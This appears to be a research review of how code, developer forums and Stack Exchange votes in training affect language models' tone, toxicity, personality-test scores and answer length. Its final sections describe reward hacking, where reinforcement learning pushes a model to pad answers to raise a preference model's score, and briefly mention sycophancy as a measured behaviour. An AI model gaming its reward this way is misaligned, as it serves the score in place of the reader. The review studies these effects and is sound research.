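Code helped most on tasks where the answer had a formal structure or involved numbers, and it hurt performance on some tasks that depend on English or on facts. Longer training does not explain the pattern, because models given extra web text instead of code reached only about 15% on the logical notation but 82% on the passive sentences.

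Most effects went in the same direction in the competitive setting. Arithmetic improved until code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then got worse, presumably because the models had seen too little English to follow the questions. Performance on passive sentences also fell more steeply.

The task closest to conversation, among those the paper discusses in detail, tests whether a model understands implied meaning. One person asks, "But aren't you afraid?", another replies that sharks never attack anybody, and the model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. Petty and colleagues list this among the tasks that code harms, but the fitted change is about one percentage point at most, and it is slightly positive in the additive setting. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about attitude, since a model can understand an indirect answer and still be curt.

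Across many kinds of non-programming tasks, adding code made results more varied and improved the best quarter of them, but did not significantly change the average. Petty and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should train on more code than popular open corpora contain, though they did not study post-training. Their suggestion is also based only on tests of ability, so a company that followed it would not know how the extra code affected the chatbot's manner.

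*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared adding code in pretraining with adding it in later instruction training. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on largely Chinese text with about 50 gigabytes of Python. Code in pretraining raised the scores on all four general reasoning tests, although the gain on science questions was only 0.1 points. Code in instruction training had mixed effects. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the one without on about 26.5 billion, so the two differed in the amount of training data as well as in code. The study also does not show whether the timing of developer text affects anything besides reasoning, as the timing of the written reflections did in Minder and colleagues' experiment on values.

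### Removing code and social text from the Pile

Alongside their tests of filters, Longpre and colleagues ran the ablation most relevant to tone. They sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups, then pretrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and nine more, each with a different group removed. They tested the models for toxic writing without further training, so the results describe base models.

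The names of the groups are a little misleading. The "code" group contains GitHub, a set of mathematical problems, and all of Stack Exchange. The "social" group contains Hacker News and the Ubuntu chat logs, along with proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, and film and YouTube subtitles. Developer discussion is split between the two groups, and no model was trained with all of it removed.

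Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API classifier to identify toxic output. For two of their three measures, they had each model continue excerpts from web pages, some toxic and some harmless, 25 times each. Both measures are the share of excerpts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For the third, the models completed sentences about gender, race and religion, and the team recorded the average share of toxic completions. The overall score appears to be the average percentage change across the three measures.

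| Group removed | Share of data removed | Toxic excerpts | Harmless excerpts | Identity sentences | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.9% | 45.4% | 4.6% | 0 |
| Code | 19.1% | 87.6% | 46.5% | 4.7% | +0.6 |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4% | 47.2% | 4.7% | +0.4 |
| Legal | 9.0% | 88.2% | 46.1% | 4.7% | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0% | 49.4% | 4.8% | +4.2 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | 88.0% | 42.1% | 4.3% | −5.2 |
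| Books | 6.9% | 87.4% | 43.5% | 4.0% | −6.2 |

Removing nearly a fifth of the corpus, including all of GitHub and Stack Exchange, barely changed the overall score. Removing books, about a third as much text, lowered it by 6.2. That drop makes sense because the books in the Pile contain a lot of profanity and sexual material. "OpenWeb" consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted.

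The test can detect larger effects. When the same team filtered out the 2.6% of the Pile that the classifier rated most toxic, the score fell by 9.2, and their strictest filter lowered it by 31.1. If GitHub and Stack Exchange had been a major source of the model's abusive language, removing them should have lowered the score noticeably.

The rise of 0.6 probably means nothing. Removing court filings and patents had a slightly larger effect, though such texts seem unlikely to make a model polite. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the score would vary between two runs on identical data. The measurement itself may also vary. The full-Pile model's figure for harmless excerpts is 44.4% in their results for filters but 45.4% in the comparison of groups. Whether this difference comes from a typing error or a second measurement, it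 is about as large as the change from removing code.

The percentages are also much higher than the share of continuations that were toxic, because the model had 25 chances to write something toxic for each excerpt. If every harmless excerpt carried the same risk, 45.4% would correspond to about 2.4% of continuations, and the 46.5% without code to about 2.5%.

A small rise could occur even if code had no influence on tone. Removing code raises every other source's share of the corpus. Books, for example, go from 6.9% of the full corpus to 8.5% of what is left. The larger share of profane novels might hide any reduction in rudeness from losing programmers' conversations. A future experiment could avoid this by replacing the code with neutral text.

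The result for social text is harder to interpret because its overall change of +0.4 combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Without the social sources, the model continued toxic excerpts with toxic text less often, but it wrote toxic text more often after harmless excerpts. The drop for toxic excerpts was the largest for any group, although social text made up barely 1% of the data. With only one run, this drop could as easily be noise as a sign that chat logs and film dialogue teach a model to answer abuse with abuse. Removing academic papers, an unlikely source of toxic language, also lowered the figure for toxic excerpts by 2.4 points. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of Hacker News and the Ubuntu logs, because they are grouped with parliamentary speeches and film scripts.

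None of the prompts resembled a bug report or a pull request, so, as with the cookery question earlier, a real effect could have been missed. A model trained on GitHub could have been as polite about celebrities as one trained without it, but much ruder to a newcomer who forgot to attach an error log. The prompts may also have inflated the effect of OpenWeb, since the excerpts came from a very similar collection of pages.

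Another limitation is that the classifier looks for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, so it is likely to miss condescension. It would not flag a reply such as "Duplicate, closing."

So the experiment gives some evidence against the idea that code and Stack Exchange make a base model more abusive on all subjects. It rules out a large effect, at least in a model of this size, but has very little bearing on terseness and none on politics.

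### Code Llama and StarCoder

Meta's researchers made the Code Llama models by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. Meta had originally trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, of which only 80 billion were code. *Code Llama* (2023) tested both families for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

Comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 is not a proper ablation, because the models differ in the amount of training as well as the kind of text. Code Llama also went through a later stage that taught it to handle long files. Its training data excluded issues and commits, so any attitudes it picked up from the code would have had to come mainly from the files themselves, including their comments and documentation.

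The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. For toxicity, the models continued sentences about minority groups. For sentiment, they completed the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups, and a program called VADER rated the results from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The table shows results for the base models.

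| Parameters | Model | True and informative | Toxic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Llama 2 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 0.304 |
| 7 billion | Code Llama | 26.2% | 22.6% | 0.230 |
| 13 billion | Llama 2 | 41.9% | 26.1% | 0.330 |
| 13 billion | Code Llama | 33.3% | 22.5% | 0.176 |
| 34 billion | Llama 2 | 43.5% | 21.2% | 0.318 |
| 34 billion | Code Llama | 34.6% | 17.6% | 0.255 |

With the extra code, toxicity rose slightly in the smallest model and fell in the two larger ones. Truthfulness dropped by seven to nine points at every size. That drop fits the losses in factual knowledge that Petty and colleagues found, but it may also reflect less informative answers, since the score requires answers to be both truthful and informative.

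The sentiment scores fell at all three model sizes, from an average of 0.317 to 0.220, which means that Code Llama wrote about people more neutrally. The dry, impersonal style of technical writing could explain this. But VADER uses a dictionary of emotionally loaded words, so text that drifts into lists or code would also score close to zero. The test also covers only how a model describes third parties, and a model that writes flatly about actors and politicians might still be friendly to its user.

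Most of the sentiment gap disappeared once Meta had turned both families into assistants. The average was then 0.471 for Llama 2 and 0.440 for Code Llama, and the smallest Code Llama scored higher than its Llama 2 counterpart. Toxicity was almost zero in both families, but the gap in truthfulness grew to between 20 and 26 points. Any effect the extra code had on tone was therefore much easier to mask than its effect on truthfulness. However, the two families received different post-training. Meta trained the Code Llama assistants partly on answers that Llama 2 had written, including safe responses to hostile prompts, so some of their politeness came from Llama 2.

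Meta also tested a version of StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter programming model from another team. StarCoder's training data included GitHub issues and commits, so it contained far more developer discussion than Code Llama's additional training data. StarCoder scored 10.4% on toxicity, the lowest of the base models compared, and 0.310 on sentiment, about the same as Llama 2.

StarCoder's low toxicity counts against the idea that training on code simply makes a model's writing colder, but it may not be a sign of good character. StarCoder also had the worst truthfulness score of the base models, at 22.8%, which suggests that it was weak at general English. A model that can't continue a hateful sentence coherently will often produce something that a classifier labels harmless. StarCoder also differs from the Llama models in size, design and nearly all of its training data. These 2023 results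 are useful mainly as a warning against treating a single toxicity score as a measure of manners.

### The missing measurements

The studies covered here did not test whether code in pretraining makes an assistant curt or libertarian. None measured how long the models' replies were, whether they included a greeting, or whether they talked down to the reader. None asked models about taxes, surveillance, software patents or paywalled research, or compared a model's tone on a bug report with its tone on a recipe. None gave models pretrained on different amounts of code the same post-training and then examined their manners.

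Such experiments are possible in principle. Minder and colleagues measured values after changing a different kind of pretraining text, and another team measured toxicity after adding text from 4chan, a notoriously rude forum, to a corpus. To separate the influence of code from that of developer forums, a team would need four corpora: one with both, one with only code, one with only forums, and one with neither. Ordinary web text would replace whatever was left out, and the team would have to find and remove any developer forum threads in it.

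Five runs for each corpus would produce 20 models. Aryabumi and colleagues needed 4,736 chip-hours to train one of their small models on 200 billion tokens, so the whole experiment would take about 95,000 chip-hours. That is a lot of compute, but they trained more than 20 models for their own study. Models this small are poor at conversation, so the team running the experiment would probably have to judge them on how they continue an issue thread or a comment under a recipe.

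Aryabumi and colleagues have already had models trained with and without code answer the same 200 everyday prompts. If they kept the answers, someone could do a rough first comparison in an afternoon by counting the words and greetings.

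## Personality tests after further training on developer text

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) gave Meta's base model Llama-3-8B continued pretraining (more next-token training) on different kinds of text, including developer text, then had each resulting model fill in a personality questionnaire. Two models trained on programmers' text scored lower on extraversion than the original, and one of them also scored lower on agreeableness. These are the most direct results available on developer text and character, but most of the differences are no larger than random answers would produce.

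### Eleven variants of one model

The team made eleven variants, each trained on a different mix of sources from the Pile. Each variant got one pass over 68.6 million tokens, an amount set by the smallest source, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg. This is small compared with Llama 3's pretraining, for which Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens, over 200,000 times as much.

The researchers used GPT-5 to suggest mixes of training data for imagined characters, then reviewed the mixes. The "Technical Communicator" variant was trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub, the "Inventive Technologist" on Hacker News and GitHub, and the "Business Advisor" on Stack Exchange, Hacker News and Enron emails.

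The questionnaire was the Machine Personality Inventory, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. It adapts standard human tests of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each prompt contains a statement such as "You love to help others", and the model answers with an option from A ("Very Accurate") to E ("Very Inaccurate"). A scores 5 points and E scores 1, or the reverse if agreeing with the statement indicates less of the trait. The score for each trait is the average across its statements, so 3 is neutral.

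Some test items are poorly suited to language models. Agreeing with "Know the answers to many questions" lowers the agreeableness score, presumably because it sounds boastful in a person. A model trained on a question-and-answer site could lose points this way.

Wang and colleagues used the version with about 1,000 items. These are the average scores:

| Added text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
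|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Hacker News, GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Stack Exchange, Hacker News, Enron emails | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
| Court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Court opinions, philosophy papers | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
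| Old books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Old books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Medical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Medical papers, grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Science preprints, philosophy papers, grant abstracts | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Science preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |

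Extraversion fell from 3.33 to 2.91 in both GitHub variants. Agreeableness fell from 3.07 to 2.88 in the variant trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub, but rose slightly, to 3.11, in the one trained on Hacker News and GitHub. If programmers' text in general made models less agreeable, agreeableness should have fallen in both variants.

### Comparing the scores with chance

A model that picked one of the five options at random would average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The original Llama-3-8B was close to this, averaging between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found similar scores for GPT-NeoX, an older base model trained on the whole Pile, which averaged between 2.98 and 3.05 with standard deviations of 1.34 to 1.41.

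Jiang and colleagues say a model has a clear personality only if its scores are well away from 3 and its answers on a trait agree with one another. None of the variants meets that standard. The two GitHub variants' answers became less scattered, with standard deviations of 1.12 to 1.22, but their averages stayed close to 3. The smaller spread came from more answers near the middle of the scale, so it does not indicate a stronger character.

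The size of chance differences between two models' trait scores depends on the number of items per trait. Wang and colleagues do not give that number, so this estimate assumes an even split, with 200 items per trait. The standard error of a trait score is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, here about 1.3/√200, or 0.09. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 0.13.

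By that measure, the fall of 0.42 in extraversion is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall of 0.19 in agreeableness is about one and a half standard errors, and the gap of 0.23 between the two GitHub variants is a little under two. The table allows 55 comparisons to the original model, so two or three of them should show differences of at least two standard errors by chance.

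Another problem with the fall in extraversion is that it happened in every variant. The nine variants without GitHub averaged 3.06, a fall of about 0.27, so only the remaining 0.15 could be specific to GitHub. The variant trained on old books and Wikipedia scored 2.93, practically the same as the programmers' variants. On agreeableness, the variant trained on court opinions scored 2.86, lower than either of the programmers' variants.

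There is still some evidence that training on GitHub affects extraversion, because the two variants trained on it have the two lowest extraversion scores of the eleven. A random ranking would produce this result once in 55 times. But nobody predicted it, and with five traits and two directions (high or low) to check, the chance of finding some match of this kind is closer to one in six.

The spread of the scores is another reason for caution. Across the eleven variants, the standard deviation is 0.10 for extraversion and 0.09 for agreeableness, about the same as the 0.10 expected from eleven models guessing at random on 200 items. Openness and conscientiousness vary more, at 0.15 each, so the questionnaire may be measuring some real differences there. The variant trained on medical papers and Wikipedia scores highest on both traits.

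These estimates treat every answer as independent. All the models answered the same statements, so comparing them item by item could be more sensitive, but the paper reports only averages. It also reports only one training run for each variant and no repeat of the questionnaire. Repeats matter because models' scores vary a good deal from one administration to the next, as *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found.

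The experiment lacks a control variant that trained on 68.6 million tokens of general web text. Without one, we can't tell how much of the fall in extraversion came from the chosen text and how much from the further training itself. The experiment also can't separate the effects of code from those of conversation, because no variant trained on GitHub alone or Stack Exchange alone.

### The explanation from "I" and "you"

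Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreeableness of the Stack Exchange and GitHub variant to how its training text uses personal pronouns. In a sample of 200,000 tokens from each mix, they found that this variant's mix used "I" and "you" often. They argue that pronouns on technical forums are "transactional and often corrective", as in "You have a syntax error", and that a model trained on such exchanges learns to drop social niceties. They describe the pronouns in mathematical writing as cooperative, as in "We denote", and link this to the mathematics variant's agreeableness of 3.14, the highest of all.

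The analysis did not test this interpretation directly, though it will seem plausible to people who have asked questions on Stack Overflow. It counted pronouns and measured how much the sentiment of sentences varied, but did not count corrections or check whether "you" usually came before one. The Pile also lacks Stack Exchange's comments, where much of the sharpest correction takes place.

The Business Advisor variant is a better test of the theory. Its mix has slightly more personal pronouns, scoring −0.023 on the paper's "detachment index" against −0.022 for Stack Exchange and GitHub (lower means more "I", "we" and "you"). Its sentiment varies nearly as much, at 0.214 against 0.233. If corrective pronouns lower agreeableness, this variant should also have scored low, yet it scored 3.08, about the same as the original model. Perhaps the pronouns in Enron's emails are friendlier. But if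 frequent pronouns can explain both high and low agreeableness, depending on their assumed tone, the theory can't be used to predict agreeableness until someone measures that tone.

The paper also claims that features of the text affect personality causally, and that frequent commands such as "Fix the syntax error" increase extraversion. Its tables do not support this. Across the eleven variants, the correlation between the share of commands and extraversion is about −0.3, which is weak and in the opposite direction. Because the researchers chose what each model trained on, repeated runs could show that one mix causes different scores from another. To show that pronouns or commands are responsible, they would have to change only those features, for example by rewriting the same forum answers in a warmer tone.

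Wang and colleagues also argue that the Stack Exchange and GitHub variant reasons well because its social traits are suppressed. It scores well among the variants on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, but the original model, which had the highest extraversion of all, beat it in all seven subject groups. They acknowledge that their findings come from a single base model and may not carry over to larger ones.

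### Why base models answer questionnaires badly

When a base model takes a personality test, its choice may depend more on the letter in front of an option than on the statement it is rating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by putting 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, including Llama 3. All the models substantially favoured or avoided the option labelled A, and this tendency was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer.

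The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options to cancel the effect of the labels. The base models' averaged answers were close to uniform, regardless of model size or pretraining data. In the census, people split almost evenly between male and female, but very few say they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers did not reflect that difference.

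Census questions ask about facts that a model doesn't have, so personality statements may work somewhat better. The multiple-choice format is much the same, though, and the Machine Personality Inventory lists its options in a fixed order. Its reversed items give some protection, since a model that always picks A gets 5 points on some statements and 1 on others. The protection is complete only if half of the items are reversed. Otherwise the expected score of a model that ignores the statements is:

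score = 3 + (2*k* − 1) × (*m* − 3)

Here *k* is the share of items that count towards the trait, and *m* is the average value of the options the model picks when A counts as 5 and E as 1. If 60% of the items count towards extraversion and a model leans towards A, so that *m* is 4, it scores 3.2 regardless of what the statements mean. If further training removes the lean, the score falls to 3.0. This might be why extraversion fell after training on every kind of text, and Wang and colleagues could test this by shuffling the options.

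In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models, including Llama-3-8B, and to the assistants built from them. They repeated each item 27 times under different settings. The base models' scores varied significantly more than the assistants' on five of six traits, all except agreeableness. The assistants also scored as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. A small difference that developer text makes to a base model would matter to users only if it lasted through the training that turns the model into an assistant. Wang and colleagues did not turn their variants into assistants, so they could not test this.

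Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used a more careful method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave two personality inventories to 18 models, using 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, and checked whether the two inventories agreed with each other and with related tests. The evidence that the scores were reliable and valid was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. An 8-billion-parameter base model is relatively small and lacks that training, so it is a poor candidate for these tests.

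### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Finished assistants give steadier answers, but those answers may not match how the model behaves in use. Larger and more capable models tend to describe themselves in more flattering terms, according to work by Salecha and colleagues cited in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). An assistant that had picked up a maintainer's impatience could still agree with a test item saying that it loves to help others.

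To rule out human personality terms as the problem, Contreras wrote a new questionnaire about things that language models actually do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave its 300 items to 25 models, 30 times each. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The questionnaire was highly consistent by the usual statistical checks, but the average correlation between the models' self-report scores and the human ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scored as slightly less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, but the raters found it far more guarded.

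Verbosity, the trait closest to terseness, was the partial exception. Models' self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, although with only 25 models the uncertainty range included zero. Its correlation with the number of words they actually wrote was 0.12. Counting a model's words is therefore a better way to judge its terseness than asking it.

Other recent studies also found that models' descriptions of themselves are poor predictors of their behaviour. Han and colleagues tested twelve assistants on risk-taking, honesty, social bias and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with general statements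 to their choices in scenarios written to match those statements. Even with this matching, the models' self-descriptions predicted their choices poorly.

The strongest defence of questionnaires is that researchers have used them to measure broad traits, which predict particular actions only weakly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions about one specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. For the Big Five, 3 of 88 correlations with behaviour were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. The specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, comparable to results in people.

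That figure comes from tests in which the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and survived mainly for behaviour that seemed fixed by training, such as implicit bias. A model whose answers include a promise to be patient may behave patiently for the rest of that conversation, but this doesn't show how it will respond to a bug report in a new one.

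Serapio-García and colleagues did find that when they used a prompt to set a model's personality, its questionnaire scores and the social media posts it wrote both changed, and the two agreed. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a prompt for an agreeable persona also raised the agreeableness score sharply, but it had almost no effect on sycophancy. Both studies requested a trait in the prompt, so they don't show whether questionnaire scores would reflect rudeness that no prompt requested.

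A model's answers also depend on the setting in which a question is asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five assistants to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has cooler people. Sometimes they asked directly, and sometimes as part of writing a Reddit post, a news article, a school essay or a video script. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two settings, and changing the setting had a much larger effect than rewording the prompt. A bare questionnaire is also a setting, and it may not bring out rudeness that a model learned from developer forums. These problems also affect political questionnaires.

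### Measuring behaviour

The alternative is a behavioural probe, which scores what a model writes instead of relying on its opinion of itself. Contreras used 20 everyday requests that invited a behaviour without requiring it, and collected five replies per request from each model. Raters then scored the replies against plain statements.

Wang and colleagues' variants are base models, so a personality test would have to ask them to continue documents, such as an issue thread or a recipe page. Raters who didn't know which variant wrote each continuation could mark it as curt or not. If 40% of one variant's continuations were curt and 30% of another's, the test would need about 350 independent continuations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model of this size could produce that much text with modest effort.

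Human raters would be worth the expense for at least part of a study that tests a model's personality after further training on developer text. In Contreras's study, three language models also rated the replies, and their verbosity scores correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than the human raters' scores did (0.44). On responsiveness, which Contreras defines as how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, the tested models' self-descriptions agreed better with the language-model judges (0.53) than with the human raters (0.18). That gap was only just significant, but a study that relied on AI judges alone could conclude that a questionnaire works when human readers would disagree.

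Nobody appears to have published a behavioural probe of this kind, or even a personality questionnaire, that compares a code-specialised model with its general counterpart. The closest is Meta's comparison of Code Llama with Llama 2. Both families can be downloaded, so anyone with suitable prompts could test whether their manners differ, though the result would not isolate the effect of developer text.

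## Terseness and the use of forum votes as a reward

Stack Overflow's rules against greetings and thanks could make a model terse in two ways. The model could learn to imitate the site's answers, either in pretraining or because a developer uses them as examples in supervised fine-tuning. A developer could also treat the site's votes as a measure of quality and train the model to write what programmers upvote. Training on votes may teach a different style than imitation does, because it rewards whatever separates a popular answer from a less popular one to the same question, rather than the style of a typical answer.

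Nearly all the evidence on both routes concerns length, which is only part of terseness.

### Imitating forum answers

Models do copy the length of the answers they train on, up to a point. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* compares four sets of example answers with what the resulting models wrote on test prompts:

| Example answers | Average tokens per example | Average tokens per model answer |
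|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000 machine-written answers) | 51 | 86 |
| AlpaGasus (1,000 Alpaca answers chosen for quality) | 64 | 100 |
| The 1,000 longest Alpaca answers | 257 | 225 |
| LIMA (1,000 answers, many from forums) | 531 | 212 |

Forum answers aren't short by this standard, though. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues found that accepted Stack Overflow answers averaged 214 tokens, about four times the length of an Alpaca example. Training on Stack Overflow's answers instead of Alpaca's would probably produce a wordier model. The site's terseness seems to come more from people leaving out things like thanks and sympathy than from writing little.

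Stack Overflow answers are short compared with those on its sister sites. The average one is about 40% as long as an answer on the physics site, according to figures in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). But Liu (2026) reports in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* that answers on the technical sites grew longer after the release of ChatGPT, so a newer copy of the data would give a model longer answers to imitate.

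The best-known test of forum answers as training examples is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues made an assistant from a 65-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. In a side experiment, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from one source at a time. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of five replies to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was highest after training on filtered Stack Exchange answers (3.83), followed by articles from the how-to site wikiHow (3.49) and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers (3.33).

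Votes were only part of that selection. The filter took the top answer to highly rated questions and required a score of at least 10. It also dropped answers under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. At about four characters per token, the minimum is about 300 tokens, so an answer of the average length Kabir and colleagues found would have been too short to include. The Stack Exchange answers in the main LIMA set averaged more than 500 tokens.

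The half-point gain from filtering could have come from the votes, the length or the impersonal style, because Zhou and colleagues did not test these separately. Length alone can make a judge prefer an answer. When GPT-4 compared two of the models in the table above, the one trained on the longest Alpaca answers beat the one trained on LIMA's examples 46% of the time and lost 28%.

The experiment shows that well-chosen forum answers can make a model more helpful, as rated by ChatGPT. It can't show whether such answers make a model terse, because the filter had removed the tersest ones and nobody graded tone. The main LIMA set also included 200 answers written by the researchers. Many of these acknowledge the question before answering it, an opening that Stack Overflow's editors would probably cut.

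### From votes to a reward

Votes have been used as a training signal since at least Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the source of the fourteen sample conversations described earlier. The team wanted a preference model, which is a model that scores how good an answer is. Human judgements are expensive, so they first trained it on comparisons that internet users had already made for free.

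They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes got −1. The logarithm keeps a few popular answers from dominating, and acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. The team then drew two answers with different scores from each question that had them, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

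Suppose someone asks how to undo a commit and accepts a reply that is a single command with 14 upvotes. That reply scores 5, because log₂(15) rounds to 4 and acceptance adds 1. Another reply, a long tutorial with 6 upvotes, scores 3, because log₂(7) rounds to 3. The command is therefore the "good" answer in this pair and the tutorial is the "bad" one.

The preference model assigns its own numbers, *r*, to the two texts, and training reduces this loss:

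loss = log(1 + e^(*r*_bad − *r*_good))

If the model initially gives the command 0.5 and the tutorial 1.2, the loss is log(1 + e^0.7), or about 1.10. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the first number and lower the second. Once the numbers reach 1.5 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.26. The votes determine only which answer the loss treats as better, so a narrow lead in votes counts as much as a large one.

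The preference model's ratings can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If programmers consistently upvoted bare commands over tutorials, an assistant trained this way would learn to give bare commands.

Askell and colleagues used the votes less directly, training on them as a middle stage before a smaller set of comparisons closer to the final task. They also found that it worked better to split each pair of answers into two simpler pairs. Each new pair showed the same answer twice, once labeled "good" and once labeled "bad", and the model learned which label fit. They added a second loss that trained the model to predict the text of the better answer. This combined both routes, since the model learned to imitate popular answers as well as rank them. They suspected that without the imitation, a preference model tends to pick up trivial features such as length.

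In 2023, Lambert and three colleagues published a Stack Exchange preference dataset that scores answers by upvotes, and other teams have used it to train assistants. The largest effort described in detail is *WorldPM* (2025), by Wang, Lin and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They made about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, after finding that its votes predicted people's preferences in other settings better than votes from Reddit or Quora. Votes from the mathematics site alone worked nearly as well as those from the whole network. They added the resulting model to Qwen's internal training pipeline and recorded gains of 4% to 8% on their own tests, but did not test whether it changed the assistant's manners.

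### Votes tend to reward longer answers

The undo-a-commit example is a little misleading, because the longer answer usually gets more upvotes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100,000 pairs of answers from the public Stack Exchange set and found that the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of them. A preference model can learn that longer is better even from a site where answers are short overall, because it learns only from the difference between two answers to the same question.

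To follow this bias through training, they trained a reward model (also called a preference model) on the votes and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant that had already learned from Stack Exchange answers. When the assistant wrote eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the answers' length. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens. It might have grown further, but the answers were already close to the experiment's length limit.

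Singhal and colleagues also did the same with two sets of preferences that did not come from forum votes. In the more extreme case, where people had compared answers to general questions, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 53% for Stack Exchange. Votes on technical answers therefore seem to carry more information besides length than the other preferences did.

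To remove the imbalance, the team discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap, then trained again. The correlation between reward and length fell to about −0.09, and the assistant's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the 203 it had started with. Language models imitating human raters chose these short answers over those from the standard training in 57% of comparisons.

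This is the best evidence that forum votes can make a model briefer. Once longer answers had no advantage, the reward model had to rely on other features of popular answers, and the assistant trained with it wrote less. But the experiment doesn't identify those features, and in the only other setting where the same balancing worked, answers did not become shorter than they were at the start.

Scale may have a similar effect. The votes in Wang, Lin and colleagues' data also favoured longer answers, and early in training their preference model relied on length even more than the voters did. It picked the right answer 82% of the time when that was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy kept rising when the right answer was shorter and held steady when it was longer. The team also had a Qwen assistant write 256 replies to each prompt and used the preference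 model to choose the best. The chosen replies got shorter as the preference model trained, and the 72-billion-parameter version chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter version. Whether a preference model trained on votes pushes an assistant towards padding or brevity may therefore depend on its size, with small models favouring padding.

### Why the bias is common

Preference training of all kinds tends to lengthen answers. This usually begins with a small, reasonable preference for longer answers, which often contain more of what the reader needs. The reward model then exaggerates that preference because length is easier to detect than correctness. When it cannot distinguish the right answer, it can still do better than chance by picking the longer one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a compression problem, in which the reward model must reduce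 many qualities to one number, and that number captures length more easily than a subtle quality like conciseness. Reinforcement learning then favors whatever raises the number, and adding words is among the simplest ways to do that.

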